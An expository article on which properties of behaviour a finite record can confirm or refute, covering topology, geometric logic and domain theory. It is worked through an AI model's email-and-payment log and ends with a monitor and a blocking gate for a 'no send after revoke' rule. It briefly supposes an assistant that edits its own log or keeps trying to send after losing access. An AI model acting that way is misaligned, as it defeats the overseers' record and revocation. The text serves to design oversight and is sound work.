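# Finitely observable properties of AI behaviour: what can be confirmed, refuted, or neither

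## Confirming and refuting a property from a finite record

A property of a system's behaviour is finitely observable if, whenever the system has it, some finite record of what the system did is enough to show that it does. Halting is the standard example. Genin and Kelly (2017) point out in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* that someone watching an unknown program can verify that it halts, if it does, but can never verify that it will run forever, since it may always halt later. Computer scientists worked out the logic of this asymmetry mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, for programs with no natural end. Philosophers of science found much the same structure in the relation between a hypothesis and the data for it.

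An AI agent that reads mail, calls tools and moves money leaves a finite log. The people responsible for it have requirements such as "never do this" or "always do that in the end", and most of these concern a future without a fixed end. Before anyone builds a monitor for a requirement, it helps to know whether any log could show that the requirement holds, or that it fails.

### An assistant and its log

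Consider an assistant with access to one person's email and bank account. Its log contains six kinds of entry:

- *request*: the user asks the assistant for something;
- *answer*: the assistant replies to the user;
- *approve*: the user authorises an outgoing email or payment;
- *send*: an email or payment goes out;
- *revoke*: the user withdraws the assistant's access;
- *tick*: the clock marks another minute.

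Each entry is an event. A real log would also hold recipients, amounts and text, but the definitions need only the kind of each event. Σ is the set of six events, Σ* is the set of finite sequences of them, and Σ^ω is the set of infinite ones. A trace is the sequence of events of one run. For convenience, we treat every complete run as infinite. If the assistant shuts down, the clock goes on ticking. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, similarly repeated the final state of a terminated program forever. A prefix is a finite beginning of a trace, and it is all an observer has at any moment.

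*Formal Specification* (Tripakis, 2019) defines a property as the set P of infinite traces that meet some requirement. Two wordings of a requirement that pick out the same traces therefore express the same property.

A property P is confirmable if every trace in P has a prefix whose continuations all lie in P. "The assistant sends something at some point" is confirmable because the first *send* in the log proves it, whatever happens later. The definition does not require that the observer ever find out if the assistant never sends. For this reason, Abramsky (1987) remarks in *Domain Theory and the Logic of Observable Properties* that "semi-observability" would be the more exact word.

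P is refutable if every trace outside P has a prefix with no continuation in P. Such a prefix is called a bad prefix. For example, the requirement that sends never outnumber approvals is refutable. The log "request, send" is a bad prefix for it, because the assistant sent an email before the user had approved any, and no later approval can change that. The requirement is not confirmable, because after any prefix that satisfies it, the assistant might still send enough emails to outnumber the approvals.

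A property that is both confirmable and refutable is decidable by observation. "One of the first hundred events is a send" is decidable because the first hundred events settle it either way. "The assistant sends before the hundredth tick" is not decidable, because Σ^ω includes traces in which the clock stops after three ticks while requests keep arriving, and no prefix of such a trace rules out a send before the hundredth tick. Genin and Kelly handle this by letting background assumptions fix the set of possibilities. If the observer can assume that the clock never stops, those traces are excluded and the property becomes decidable.

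Some properties can be neither confirmed nor refuted from a finite record, such as "the assistant eventually stops sending for good." No matter how many messages the record contains, the assistant might never send another, and no matter how long it has been silent, it might resume.

### "And", "or" and "not"

If P and Q are both confirmable, so is "P and Q". When a trace satisfies both, one prefix proves P and another proves Q. Both prefixes begin the same trace, so the longer one extends the shorter and proves "P and Q". The same argument works for any finite number of properties. It fails for infinitely many, because the prefixes may grow without limit, and then no single prefix is long enough. For example, "event n is not a send" is decidable, and therefore confirmable, for each number n, but no prefix proves the conjunction of all these statements, which is "the assistant never sends".

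A disjunction of confirmable properties is confirmable even if it has infinitely many members. A trace that satisfies the disjunction satisfies at least one member, and the prefix that confirms that member also confirms the disjunction. For example, "the assistant sends at some point" is the infinite disjunction "event 1 is a send, or event 2 is a send, and so on".

The negation of a confirmable property may not be confirmable. A finite record can confirm "the assistant sends at some point", but not its negation, "the assistant never sends". Vickers (2008), in *Issues of logic, algebra and topology in ontology*, illustrates this with a visit to the zoo. Finding a lion establishes that there is one, but failing to find one establishes very little, because the lions may be asleep out of view, or there may be none at this zoo and plenty in Africa. Knowing what counts as observing a lion doesn't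 give us a way to observe the absence of lions.

Carcassi and Aidala (2021), in *Experimental verifiability and topology*, arrive at nearly the same rules for statements in physics. Their verifiable statements allow finite "and" and countable "or" but no "not", while their decidable statements allow "not" together with finite "and" and finite "or". The restriction to countable "or" excludes nothing on traces, because six kinds of event yield only countably many prefixes, and any disjunction of confirmable properties is equivalent to a list of the prefixes that prove it. The rules are reversed for refutable properties. Any number of them joined by "and" is still refutable, but joining them by "or" is guaranteed to give a refutable property only when there are finitely many. A policy document can therefore contain any number of refutable prohibitions, and every violation of the combined requirement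 will still show in the log.

### The prefix topology

A topology on a set is a choice of certain subsets, the open sets, such that the empty set and the whole set are open, any union of open sets is open, and any finite intersection of open sets is open. Since "or" corresponds to union and "and" to intersection, the argument above has already shown that the confirmable properties form a topology on Σ^ω. (The empty property counts as confirmable because it contains no trace that would need a proof, and the property of all traces because the empty prefix proves it.)

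For a prefix u, let [u] be the set of all infinite traces that begin with u. For instance, [request, send] contains every run that begins with a request followed by a send. These sets are the basic open sets of the topology, which is called the Cantor topology, and a set is open exactly when it is a union of them. Two basic open sets are nested if one prefix extends the other, and disjoint otherwise. Two traces are close when they agree on a long beginning. For example, as n grows, the runs that tick n times and then send converge to the run that only ticks.

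Achilleos and Kyriakou (2026), in *A Topological Framework for Finite Behavioural Observations and Verification*, prove in a general form that the confirmable properties are exactly the open ones. They define a verifier as a function that assigns each finite observation either 1, for "confirmed", or 0, for "no verdict yet". A verifier must be sound, so that an observation receives 1 only if everything compatible with it has the property, and monotone, so that a more informative observation never loses the verdict. A property is verifiable if some verifier assigns 1 to at least one observation of each thing that has the property. If P is open, the verifier that assigns 1 to exactly those u with [u] ⊆ P verifies it. Conversely, if a verifier for P exists, soundness makes P the union of the sets [u] that it accepts, so P is open. The proof applies to logs and to any other collection of finite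 observations that can serve as basic open sets, and a richer collection gives a finer topology with more confirmable properties. Achilleos and Kyriakou also show that comparing whole infinite traces instead of prefixes makes every set open. Every limit on confirmation in this setting therefore comes from the finiteness of the record.

A set is closed if its complement is open, so the refutable properties are the closed sets. The properties decidable by observation are the sets that are both open and closed.

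### Confirmed, refuted or never settled

A property classed as "neither" may still be settled on many individual traces. In topology, the interior of P is the largest open set inside P, the exterior is the interior of P's complement, and the boundary is whatever remains. Kelly, in *Topology of Science*, reads these three sets as forecasts about inquiry: P will be verified on a trace in the interior, refuted on a trace in the exterior, and never decided on a trace in the boundary. Every prefix of a boundary trace has some continuations in P and others outside it.

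| Property | Confirmed on (interior) | Refuted on (exterior) | Never settled on (boundary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends at some point | traces with a send | no trace | traces without a send |
| Sends never outnumber approvals | no trace | traces where at some point they do | all other traces |
| One of the first hundred events is a send | traces where this is so | all other traces | no trace |
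| The assistant eventually stops sending for good | no trace | no trace | every trace |
| The assistant sends exactly once | no trace | traces with two or more sends | traces with one send or none |

An open set contains none of its boundary, and a closed set contains all of it. "Exactly once" contains only part of its boundary, so a finite record can fail to settle it in two ways. On a run with a single send, the property is true but never verified, because a second send always remains possible. Kelly calls this Hume's problem. On a run with no sends, the property is false but never refuted, because the one send may still come. This is Popper's problem.

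Boundaries also show where the wording of a requirement is ambiguous. Suppose a policy states that the user must approve before the assistant first sends. On one reading, an approval has to occur and no send may precede it. On another, the policy only forbids a send with no earlier approval. The readings differ only on runs that contain neither an approval nor a send, and these runs are exactly the boundary of both properties. If such a run counts as a failure, the policy is confirmable but not refutable. If it counts as a success, the policy is refutable but not confirmable. Few people who write such a policy will have considered these runs, but the kind of monitor they can have depends on how the runs are classified.

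An observer on the boundary can sometimes still settle on the truth if temporary errors are allowed. Genin and Kelly define a limiting verifier as a method that settles permanently on a true conclusion implying the property exactly when the property holds. It may err before then and need not signal that it has settled. For "the assistant eventually stops sending for good", one such method conjectures after each event that the latest send was the last. If the sends stop, the conjecture stops changing and is correct from then on; otherwise it keeps changing forever. The properties with a limiting verifier are the countable unions of closed sets in the prefix topology, and "the assistant goes on sending forever" is not one of them.

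### Safety and liveness

Engineers who specify software usually divide requirements differently, into safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens, and liveness properties, which require that some good thing eventually does. Alpern and Schneider defined both formally. They argued that when a safety property fails, it fails at an identifiable point and no continuation can repair the failure, so every violating trace has a bad prefix. Safety properties are therefore the refutable ones, the closed sets. For liveness, their definition is that every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies the property. In topological terms, a liveness property is a dense set, one that meets every non-empty open set. Its exterior is empty, so no finite record can refute it.

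Neither liveness nor confirmability implies the other. "The assistant sends at some point" is a liveness property and is confirmable. "The assistant eventually stops sending for good" is also a liveness property, but no log can confirm it. "One of the first hundred events is a send" is confirmable but is not a liveness property, because a hundred events without a send rule it out.

Two liveness properties can also contradict each other. For example, no run satisfies both "the assistant eventually stops sending for good" and "the assistant goes on sending forever". Alpern and Schneider report that the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin disliked their definition of liveness for this reason. They kept it because they thought anything narrower would exclude requirements that people plainly regard as liveness, and they used it to prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property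 and a liveness property. A third notion, monitorability, is more lenient than either confirmability or refutability. *The complexity of being monitorable* (2026) restates Volker Diekert and Martin Leucker's definition, under which a property is monitorable if every prefix can be continued in some way that brings a final verdict.

### Where the idea came from

Leslie Lamport introduced safety and liveness in 1977, while working on proofs that concurrent programs are correct. The topology came from the mathematical theory of what programs mean. According to Abramsky, Plotkin's 1981 lecture notes already stated the link between observations and open sets, clearly though briefly, and Michael Smyth developed it into a research programme in 1983 by treating open sets as properties that a computation can confirm. Smyth's paper prompted Plotkin to propose to Alpern and Schneider that safety properties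 are the closed sets and liveness properties the dense ones. In his 1987 thesis, Abramsky built a logic of observable properties, known as geometric logic, on the same foundation, and Vickers wrote a textbook on it, *Topology via Logic*, in 1989. In the philosophy of science, Kevin Kelly characterised verifiable, falsifiable and decidable hypotheses topologically for one class of spaces, and *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (2016) extends the result to arbitrary spaces.

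### Observation, computation and cost

Smyth took an open set to be a semi-decidable property, one that a program can confirm. Abramsky preferred to leave computability out of the foundations and ask only whether a finite amount of information is enough to confirm the property. The difference matters for building a monitor, a program that reads the trace as it grows and outputs "satisfied", "violated" or "not yet known".

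An artificial example separates open properties from those a monitor can confirm. Number all computer programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let n be the number of ticks before the assistant's first send. Consider the property "the assistant sends, and program n never halts". The first send fixes n, and no later event affects whether program n halts. The property is therefore open, and a finite record settles it on every run that contains a send. But no monitor can confirm it whenever it holds. If one could, we could use it to recognise every program that runs forever, by giving it a made-up log of n ticks and a send for each program n. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

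Even when a finite record is enough to settle whether a property holds, computing the answer or collecting the record can take impractically long. Suppose the first send comes after n ticks, and the property is "the assistant sends, and program n halts within 2^n steps". A monitor can work out the answer by running program n for that long, but if n is a hundred, this may take about 10^30 steps, and no general method is much faster. The property "one of the first trillion events is a send" is decidable by observation, but at one event per second, an observer would need about 32,000 years to refute it for an assistant that never sends.

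Computation can also settle some properties that observation cannot. For example, anyone with the code of a program that only prints ticks can prove in one line that it will never send, but they could not prove this from a log of its behaviour, however long.

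## Geometric logic and Abramsky's domain theory, worked on an agent's log

So far we have started with infinite traces and asked which sets of them a finite record can confirm. Geometric logic instead starts with finite records and the relations between them, and the traces are then the possible runs that fit. It also separates what an observer can see from what the observer only assumes. Written requirements on AI systems often mix the two.

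### Formulae as observations

A geometric formula is built from atoms, which are statements an observer can check directly, using "and" (∧), "or" (∨, or ⋁ for a possibly infinite list of alternatives), equality and "there exists" (∃). True (⊤) and false (⊥) are also formulae. False is the "or" of an empty list, so nobody can confirm it. If the log records recipients, "there is a message that the assistant sent and whose recipient is Alice" is a geometric formula, and a single email from the assistant to Alice confirms it.

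The logic has no "not", "implies" or "for all". Vickers leaves out "not" for the reason the zoo visit illustrated, and the other two raise similar problems. Being able to recognise an approved payment does not tell an auditor how to establish that all payments, including next year's, are approved. "Implies" is at least as troublesome as "not", because "not φ" is the special case "φ implies false".

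Abramsky reaches the same list of connectives through topology. He uses Sierpiński space, which has two points, 0 and 1, where {1} is open but {0} is not. We can picture it as a lamp that is off at first, may come on, and then stays on. The observable properties of a space correspond exactly to the continuous functions from it to Sierpiński space, so each property has its own lamp. "Or" is a continuous function from lamps to a lamp, even with infinitely many inputs. "Not" is not continuous, because its lamp would have to start on and go off when the other came on, and "implies" fails for the same reason. Infinite "and" also fails, because its lamp could come on only after infinitely many others had.

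The open sets of a space contain a substitute for "not φ", namely the union of all confirmable properties that are incompatible with φ. Geometric logic leaves it out because continuous maps need not preserve it, as Vickers explains in *Locales and Toposes as Spaces*. For example, let φ be "the assistant sends at some point". Every log leaves a later send possible, so no confirmable property except false is incompatible with φ, and the substitute is false. Suppose we then learn that the assistant has no way to send anything. Only traces without a send remain, and the substitute, recomputed on these traces, is true. Adding such an assumption does not change the meaning of "and" or "or".

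### Sequents as hypotheses

A sequent φ ⊢ ψ is the statement that whenever φ holds, ψ holds too. Sequents therefore express "implies", and also "for all" if the formulae contain variables, but a sequent cannot be part of a formula. A theory is a set of sequents, called its axioms. A model of the theory is an interpretation of the atoms under which every axiom holds.

For Vickers, formulae are observations and sequents are hypotheses or background assumptions. Anyone who uses a formula must know what would confirm it, but they can propose a sequent without having a way to confirm it. A theory may even contain infinitely many sequents that no one could check. Observation can still refute the theory. If we can derive φ ⊢ ⊥ from its axioms and someone observes φ, then either the observer misread the evidence or some axiom is false of the world.

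According to Vickers, a report can contradict a theory only if the theory has an axiom that ends in false. Suppose the formulae contain no variables and no axiom ends in false. If every atom is interpreted as true, every formula that is not equivalent to false holds, so every axiom holds. This interpretation is a model that agrees with anything an observer could report, so no report can contradict the theory.

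### What the observer takes for granted

To confirm "φ and ψ", an observer has to make two checks on the same thing. Vickers points out that geometric logic presupposes that these checks do not interfere with each other and that their order does not matter. A stored log meets these conditions, because reading one line does not change the others.

Live tests may not meet this requirement. Suppose a tester wants to confirm that the assistant refuses a forged invoice and that it forwards a newsletter on request. An assistant with a memory may become cautious after the invoice and then refuse the newsletter too. If the newsletter comes first, the assistant may become less cautious and pay the invoice. Each test succeeds on a fresh assistant, but no single run shows both results. The tester could write the order into the atoms, as in "it forwards the newsletter when that is the first request",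 but this turns the atoms back into statements about a log. The tester could also use two copies of the assistant in the same state, but then the observations concern everything the system could do, not one run.

The logic also assumes that an observer can establish that two things are equal, but not that they are different. Two payments to the same account number went to the same account, but two emails to different addresses may have reached the same person. Vickers asks whether anyone properly understands how to combine observations made at different times. This difficulty does not arise for a log if each atom describes everything up to some point, because later entries cannot make such an atom false.

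### The theory of a log

For each finite sequence s of the six events, let P(s) be the atom "the log begins with s". Write ε for the empty sequence and sa for s followed by the event a. The theory has three groups of axioms, for all sequences s and all events a and b:

| Name | Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ⊤ ⊢ P(ε) | Every log begins with the empty sequence. |
| Persistence | P(sa) ⊢ P(s) | A log that begins with sa also begins with s. |
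| Exclusion | P(sa) ∧ P(sb) ⊢ ⊥, if a ≠ b | Two different events cannot both come next. |

These axioms are assumptions about the equipment, even though they seem obvious. If the assistant can edit its own log, an auditor may read "request, send" at the start of the log on Monday and "request, answer" in the same place on Tuesday.

The models of the theory are exactly the finite and infinite traces. Take any model and let M be the set of sequences s for which P(s) is true. M contains ε by Start, and it contains every prefix of each of its members by Persistence. It also contains at most one sequence of each length. This is clear for length zero. If it holds for length n, any two members of length n + 1 share their first n events, and by Exclusion they share the last event as well. Each member of M therefore extends all the shorter ones, so M consists of the prefixes of a single trace, which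 is finite if M has a longest member and infinite otherwise. Conversely, the prefixes of any trace satisfy all three groups of axioms.

Vickers constructs the real numbers in much the same way, as the models of a theory. Its atoms are statements that an unknown number lies between two given fractions. One group of axioms fixes how these intervals overlap, and another guarantees that for every margin of error, some interval that narrow contains the number.

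### What the progress assumption buys

The corresponding guarantee for a log is that another event always follows:

Progress: P(s) ⊢ ⋁ P(sa), where a runs over all six events.

A finite trace s violates Progress, because P(s) is true of it but P(sa) is false for every a. Every infinite trace satisfies Progress. Adding Progress to the theory therefore leaves only the infinite traces that the previous section assumed.

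Without Progress, no non-trivial property is decidable by observation. The empty trace is then a model, and its only prefix is the empty record ε. If a property and its negation were both confirmable, one of them would hold of the empty trace, so ε would have to confirm it. But every log begins with ε, so that property would hold of every trace, and its negation of none. Even "the first event is a request" is not refutable. It is false of a log that stays empty forever, but silence is not recorded, so an observer of that log can never rule out that a request is about to arrive.

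With Progress, "the first event is not a request" becomes equivalent to "the first event is an answer, an approve, a send, a revoke or a tick", which is confirmable. The log now also records silence, because some event must come next, and if nothing else happens, that event is a tick. In the log "request, tick, tick", the assistant let two ticks pass without answering.

Progress still allows runs in which the clock stops while requests keep arriving. The assumption that excludes them is a sequent too:

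P(s) ⊢ ⋁ P(su tick), where u runs over all finite sequences.

This is the assumption that made "the assistant sends before the hundredth tick" decidable.

No log could refute Progress or the clock assumption, since an observer can always continue a finite log with endless ticks. A verdict that depends on them is therefore only as reliable as the logging system. If the disk fills or the logging process crashes, the record stops without showing whether the assistant stopped too.

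### Two requirements as sequents

The requirement "no send after revoke" becomes one sequent for each sequence s that contains a *revoke*:

P(s send) ⊢ ⊥

The requirement "every request is answered" becomes one sequent for each sequence s, if we let any later answer count:

P(s request) ⊢ ⋁ P(s request u answer), where u runs over all finite sequences.

The log "revoke, tick, send" refutes the ban on sending. Since "revoke, tick" is one of the sequences s, the observation entails false by the corresponding axiom.

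No finite log refutes the requirement to answer. Let t be any finite log, and suppose it continues with an answer followed by endless ticks. This trace satisfies every axiom, including the requirement to answer, and makes P(t) true. The rules of inference derive only sequents that hold in every model of the axioms, and P(t) ⊢ ⊥ fails in this one, so it is not derivable.

Whether a sequent can be refuted depends on whether some finite log can rule out every alternative on its right, not just on whether it ends in false. The sequent P(s request) ⊢ P(s request answer) states the stricter requirement that an answer comes immediately after each request. It does not end in false, but the log "request, tick" refutes it. The requirement implies that this log begins with "request, answer", but it begins with "request, tick", and Exclusion makes the two incompatible. No finite log can rule out every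 alternative for "every request is answered", because the answer may come arbitrarily late.

Vickers distinguishes three readings of a sequent φ ⊢ ψ, each of which amounts to a different promise about answers. On the "already done" reading, whatever confirmed φ also confirms ψ, so a log that contains the request would already contain the answer. On the "nearly done" reading, a definite procedure leads from φ to ψ, such as reading the next ten minutes of the log. On the "can be done" reading, evidence for ψ exists somewhere, but we may not know how to find it. Vickers adopts the last, because the other two do not fit the idea that axioms are hypotheses. A service agreement normally contains the "nearly done" promise, with a deadline that makes it refutable as long as the clock keeps running.

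### Domains and the Scott topology

Without Progress, the theory of a log has finite traces among its models, which represent runs that have produced only a finite amount of output. Domain theory, which Dana Scott founded around 1970 to explain what programs compute, treats such partial results as objects in their own right. It includes them because a program may produce some output and then run forever without producing more.

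A domain is a set of information states with an order ⊑, where x ⊑ y means y contains all the information in x and perhaps more. The domain has a least element, which contains no information, and every increasing sequence x₀ ⊑ x₁ ⊑ x₂ ⊑ … has a limit, the least element above all its members. The finite and infinite traces form a domain if x ⊑ y means x is a prefix of y, possibly all of it. The empty trace is the least element, and the limit of the sequence "tick", "tick, tick", … is the infinite trace of ticks.

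An element d is finite if, whenever d lies below the limit of an increasing sequence, it already lies below some member of that sequence. In the domain of traces, the finite elements are the finite traces. The infinite trace of ticks is not finite because it lies below the limit of the sequence just described but below none of its members.

A set U of elements is open in the Scott topology if further information never takes an element out of U and if, whenever the limit of an increasing sequence is in U, some member of the sequence is already in U. "The assistant never sends" fails the first condition. "The log is infinite" meets the first but fails the second, because the infinite trace of ticks is the limit of finite traces. In domains where every element is a limit of finite ones, as here, the open sets are the unions of sets of the form "everything above d" with d finite. For logs, "everything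 above s" contains exactly the traces that make P(s) true, so the Scott-open sets correspond to the geometric formulae in the atoms P(s). On the infinite traces alone, the Scott topology becomes the prefix topology.

Abramsky remarks that finite elements are both points and properties. The sequence "request, send" is a possible state of the log, and it also defines a property, "the log begins with request, send", which holds for every log that extends it.

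### Frames, points and Stone duality

Take all the geometric formulae of a theory and treat any two as the same if the axioms prove them equivalent. The result is a frame, an ordered collection with finite "and", arbitrary "or" and the law

φ ∧ ⋁ψᵢ = ⋁(φ ∧ ψᵢ).

The open sets of any topological space also form a frame. In the frame of a log, every formula reduces to a list of prefixes joined by "or". P(s) ∧ P(t) equals P(t) if t extends s, and equals false if neither sequence extends the other.

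We can recover the traces from this frame without mentioning them. A model of the theory makes some elements of the frame true. The set F of true elements has four features:

- F contains ⊤.
- If F contains φ and ψ, it contains φ ∧ ψ.
- If F contains φ, it contains everything that φ entails.
- If F contains an "or", it contains at least one of the alternatives.

Vickers shows that the models correspond exactly to the sets with these features, called completely prime filters. (A prime filter need only satisfy the condition on "or" for finite lists of alternatives, and F must not contain false.) The condition on "or" distinguishes a run from a state of partial knowledge. Suppose an observer knows only that the run is one of two traces, the first beginning with a request and the second with a send. The properties common to both traces include "the log begins with a request or a send", but neither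 of these alternatives alone.

Infinite traces appear even if we start with only finite ones. For finite logs that contain only ticks, "there are at least n ticks" is an observable property for each n. The set of all these properties is a completely prime filter. It describes the infinite trace of ticks but none of the finite logs, since no finite log has at least n ticks for every n. A space is sober if each completely prime filter of its open sets belongs to exactly one of its points. Any space we construct from observations in this way is sober.

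A theory can still have too few models. Vickers gives an example on the real line, and we can construct a similar one for logs. To the theory with Progress we add, for each infinite trace x, an axiom that the log differs from x somewhere: ⊤ ⊢ ⋁ P(s), where s runs over the sequences that are not prefixes of x. No trace satisfies all these axioms, because each trace x violates the axiom for x. Yet we cannot derive ⊤ ⊢ ⊥ from them using the rules of geometric logic. Geometric logic is therefore incomplete, because a theory can have no models and still be free of contradiction.

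The theory with Progress alone does not have this defect. Suppose the axioms do not prove P(s) ⊢ ψ. Then for at least one event a they do not prove P(sa) ⊢ ψ, since Progress would otherwise give P(s) ⊢ ψ. Repeating this step gives an infinite trace that begins with s. If the trace satisfied ψ, one of its prefixes would be among the alternatives of ψ, and the axioms would prove P(t) ⊢ ψ for every sufficiently long prefix t, contradicting the construction. The trace is therefore a counterexample to the entailment, so every entailment between formulae that holds for all infinite traces has a proof.

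Duality theorems describe when a logic and a space determine each other. Marshall Stone proved the original one in 1936, for classical propositional logic with "not". The properties of infinite logs that are decidable by observation form such a logic. A consistent set of yes-or-no answers to every decidable question ("is the fifth event a send?") fits exactly one infinite trace, so the space of infinite traces is the Stone dual of the decidable properties. The version for geometric logic links sober spaces with the frames that have enough points to tell their elements apart. Abramsky adds an interpretation for computer science to the two that mathematicians already had:

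| Logic | Topology | Computing | For the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| theory | space | data type | the axioms for P(s) |
| model | point | behaviour of a program | a trace |
| formula | open set | observable property | a list of prefixes |

### Abramsky's programme

Before Abramsky, computer scientists described programs in two largely separate ways. Denotational semantics assigned each program a mathematical object as its meaning, while program logics provided rules for proving what a program does. Designers of program logics had to devise rules that fit the meanings case by case. Abramsky's approach derives both the meanings and the rules from one description, in five steps.

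Abramsky's domain theory starts with a formal language of types, which describe kinds of data, and terms, which are programs. New types come from old ones through a fixed set of constructions, such as pairs, alternatives, functions and recursion. The type of logs is recursive because a log is either still empty or consists of one of six events followed by another log.

The second step interprets each type as a domain and each program as an element of the domain for its type. For the type of logs, this gives the domain of finite and infinite traces.

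The third step interprets each type as a propositional theory instead. Every construction adds its own formulae and axioms. For logs, these include a formula a(φ) for each event a, meaning "the first event is a, and the rest of the log satisfies φ". The atom P(request, send) becomes request(send(⊤)). Exclusion follows from the axiom that a(φ) ∧ b(ψ) = ⊥ when a and b are different events. Persistence follows from the rule that if φ entails ψ, then a(φ) entails a(ψ). The third step interprets a program by the properties that the rules can prove of it.

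The fourth step is to prove that the two interpretations are Stone duals. One formula entails another in the theory exactly when the first formula's open set in the domain is contained in the second's, and a property of a program is provable from the rules exactly when the program's meaning has that property. The provable properties of a program therefore determine its meaning.

A program that reads a log and writes an answer for each request it finds has a function type. For such types, the logic has formulae φ → ψ, meaning "the program turns every input that satisfies φ into an output that satisfies ψ". (This arrow describes functions and is not the implication that geometric logic lacks.) The rules prove, for every n, that if the input begins with n requests, the output begins with n answers. Together such facts determine the whole function. Each of them covers infinitely many inputs,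 but one test is enough to confirm it. If the program writes an answer after reading only "request", it does so for every input that begins with "request", because further input can add to the output but never remove any of it.

The fifth step applies the machinery to any system that can be described in the language. In Abramsky's phrase, one can "turn the handle" to obtain a logic for it. Abramsky presented the programme in *Domain Theory in Logical Form* (1987) at the second Symposium on Logic in Computer Science, and the paper won the symposium's Test-of-Time Award in 2007.

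The formulae in the completeness theorem express only observable properties, which limits the theorem's use for constraining programs. The rules can prove that a program answers, if it does, but no formula expresses "the program never sends".

Later work tried to extend the programme to domains that contain real numbers and probabilities. Jung (2013), in *Continuous Domain Theory in Logical Form*, reports that most of the constructions carry over, but he considered the function type an open problem. His work with M. Andrew Moshier replaced each property with a pair of open sets that do not overlap. The property is observably true on one set, observably false on the other and undecided everywhere else, which matches the three outputs of a monitor.

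### Processes with choices

Abramsky's main application to concurrency concerns systems that have several possible next steps. A trace contains one history, while a process in this sense includes all the alternatives at each stage. His domain of processes satisfies the equation

D ≅ P⁰[Σₐ D].

Here Σₐ D consists of pairs of an action a and the process that remains after it, together with an "undefined" element. P⁰ forms suitable sets of these, including the empty set. A process is thus a set of capabilities, each leading to another process. The empty set is a process that has stopped, and the undefined element marks a process that may compute internally forever without offering any action.

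The logic has two kinds of formula, one for processes and one for capabilities. The capability formula a(φ) means that the next action is a and the remaining process satisfies φ. The process formula ◇ψ means that some capability satisfies ψ, and □ψ means that all of them do. Abramsky proves that the version of this logic with finite "and" and "or" is the Stone dual of the domain D. He also proves that one process lies below another in D exactly when the two match step by step, allowing for behaviour left open by a process that may still be computing internally.

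Suppose one assistant, after a request, can either answer or send. Another makes a hidden choice when the request arrives, after which it can only answer or can only send. Both produce the same traces, but only the first satisfies

◇request(◇answer(⊤) ∧ ◇send(⊤)).

To confirm this formula, an observer has to try both continuations from the same state, and a log of one run does not allow that.

Bezhanishvili, de Groot and Venema generalise the method to many other operators in *Coalgebraic Geometric Logic* (2022). They require each new operator to turn open sets into open sets, so that a formula containing it still describes something observable.

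### Worlds, facts and the limits of instruments

People who work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents, have used this duality to connect two pictures of reality. One starts with possible worlds, and an observation narrows down which of them is actual. The other starts with facts that someone could establish and the logical relations between them, and treats a world as a complete and consistent collection of such facts. The theory of a log follows the second picture, and generates as many infinite traces as there are real numbers from only countably many prefixes.

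Two worlds that arise in this way are distinct only if some possible observation differs between them. For AI systems, finer distinctions may still be meaningful. Two assistants with different internal workings may produce the same log and so count as one point, until an engineer inspects their code. Abramsky notes that what is observable depends on the chosen interface between a process and its environment. A richer interface adds atoms to the theory and can split one point into several.

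A related idea treats the order of a domain as a kind of time. A state with more information comes after a state with less, and an observable property that holds at one state also holds at every later one. An agent that reasons only with such properties never has to withdraw a conclusion as it learns more or makes further decisions. No one has yet developed this idea into a full theory of how an agent should decide.

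A more practical dispute concerns precision. Suppose x is an unknown number between 0 and 1. "x is less than 0.5" counts as finitely observable because, if it is true, a sufficiently precise measurement shows it. "x is at least 0.5" does not count, because if x is exactly 0.5, every measurement leaves room for a slightly smaller value. The objection is that every real instrument has a smallest margin of error, so it may fail to confirm even "x is less than 0.5" when x is just below 0.5. On this view, if the definition is an idealisation anyway, it might as well require observable properties to be refutable too.

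Defenders of the definition reply that the asymmetry between confirming and refuting is part of what an observation is, as in the search for a lion, and that Sierpiński space has exactly this asymmetry. If observable properties also had to be refutable, "the assistant sends at some point" would not count as observable, even though a single log entry can confirm it.

This answers the question about symmetry but not the point about instruments. An instrument with a fixed margin of error violates the axiom in Vickers's theory of the real numbers that arbitrarily narrow intervals are available. If we drop this axiom, the models are closed intervals of any width, including single numbers, plus one model in which nothing is known. An interval that contains 0.5 in its interior satisfies neither "less than 0.5" nor "greater than 0.5". Dropping the axiom does not change the rules for "and" and "or".

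For a log, the corresponding limit is its length. Suppose an observer reads at most the first million events, and every run is at least that long. Any property this observer can confirm depends only on those events, so the observer can also refute it when it fails. The asymmetry between confirming and refuting therefore disappears once we fix the length of the record in advance. It arises when an observer can always read further but never reaches the end.

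## An assistant that must send nothing after its access is revoked

The requirement that the assistant send nothing after a *revoke* is refutable, as we saw with the log "revoke, tick, send". None of the six events restores access, so revocation is final. The requirement is not confirmable, because any log that has complied so far could continue with "revoke, send".

A monitor for this requirement has to remember only whether a *revoke* has occurred. We can copy its design from an automaton in Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which checks that a program sends no messages after it has read a file. Our version starts in the state "access":

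| State | Event | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| access | revoke | moves to "revoked" |
| access | any other event | stays in "access" |
| revoked | send | outputs "violated" |
| revoked | any other event | stays in "revoked" |

On the log "request, approve, revoke, tick, send", the monitor moves to "revoked" at the third event and outputs "violated" at the fifth. The approval makes no difference, because the requirement has no exception for emails that the user approved before revoking access. A policy with that exception would be a different property, and its monitor would have to track unused approvals.

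On the log "request, approve, send, revoke, tick, tick", the monitor moves to "revoked" at the fourth event and outputs "not yet known" throughout. This output shows that no send followed a revocation in these six events. The next event could still be a send, even after a million more ticks. The monitor never outputs "satisfied", but the property is still monitorable because every log can continue in a way that makes the monitor output "violated".

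### From a monitor to a gate

By the time the monitor outputs "violated", the email has been sent. A gate can use the same two states, but it checks each proposed *send* before it happens and blocks it if the state is "revoked". If the log lists only actions that took effect, we can prove that the log never contains a violation. The empty log contains none. If the log so far contains none, the next entry could create one only by being a *send* in the state "revoked", and the gate blocks every such *send*.

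This proof covers every future run, even if the assistant is trying to break the rule. It relies on how the gate works and uses no record of past behaviour, though clean logs can help test whether the engineers built the gate correctly. In the theory of a log, the sequents P(s send) ⊢ ⊥ for this requirement were hypotheses about the assistant. With a gate in place, they become assumptions about the equipment, as Exclusion already was.

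The log of effects is now weaker evidence about the assistant itself. An assistant that tries to send an email every minute after losing access produces the same clean log as one that never tries. Telling the two apart requires recording the refused proposals as well.

### What execution monitors can enforce

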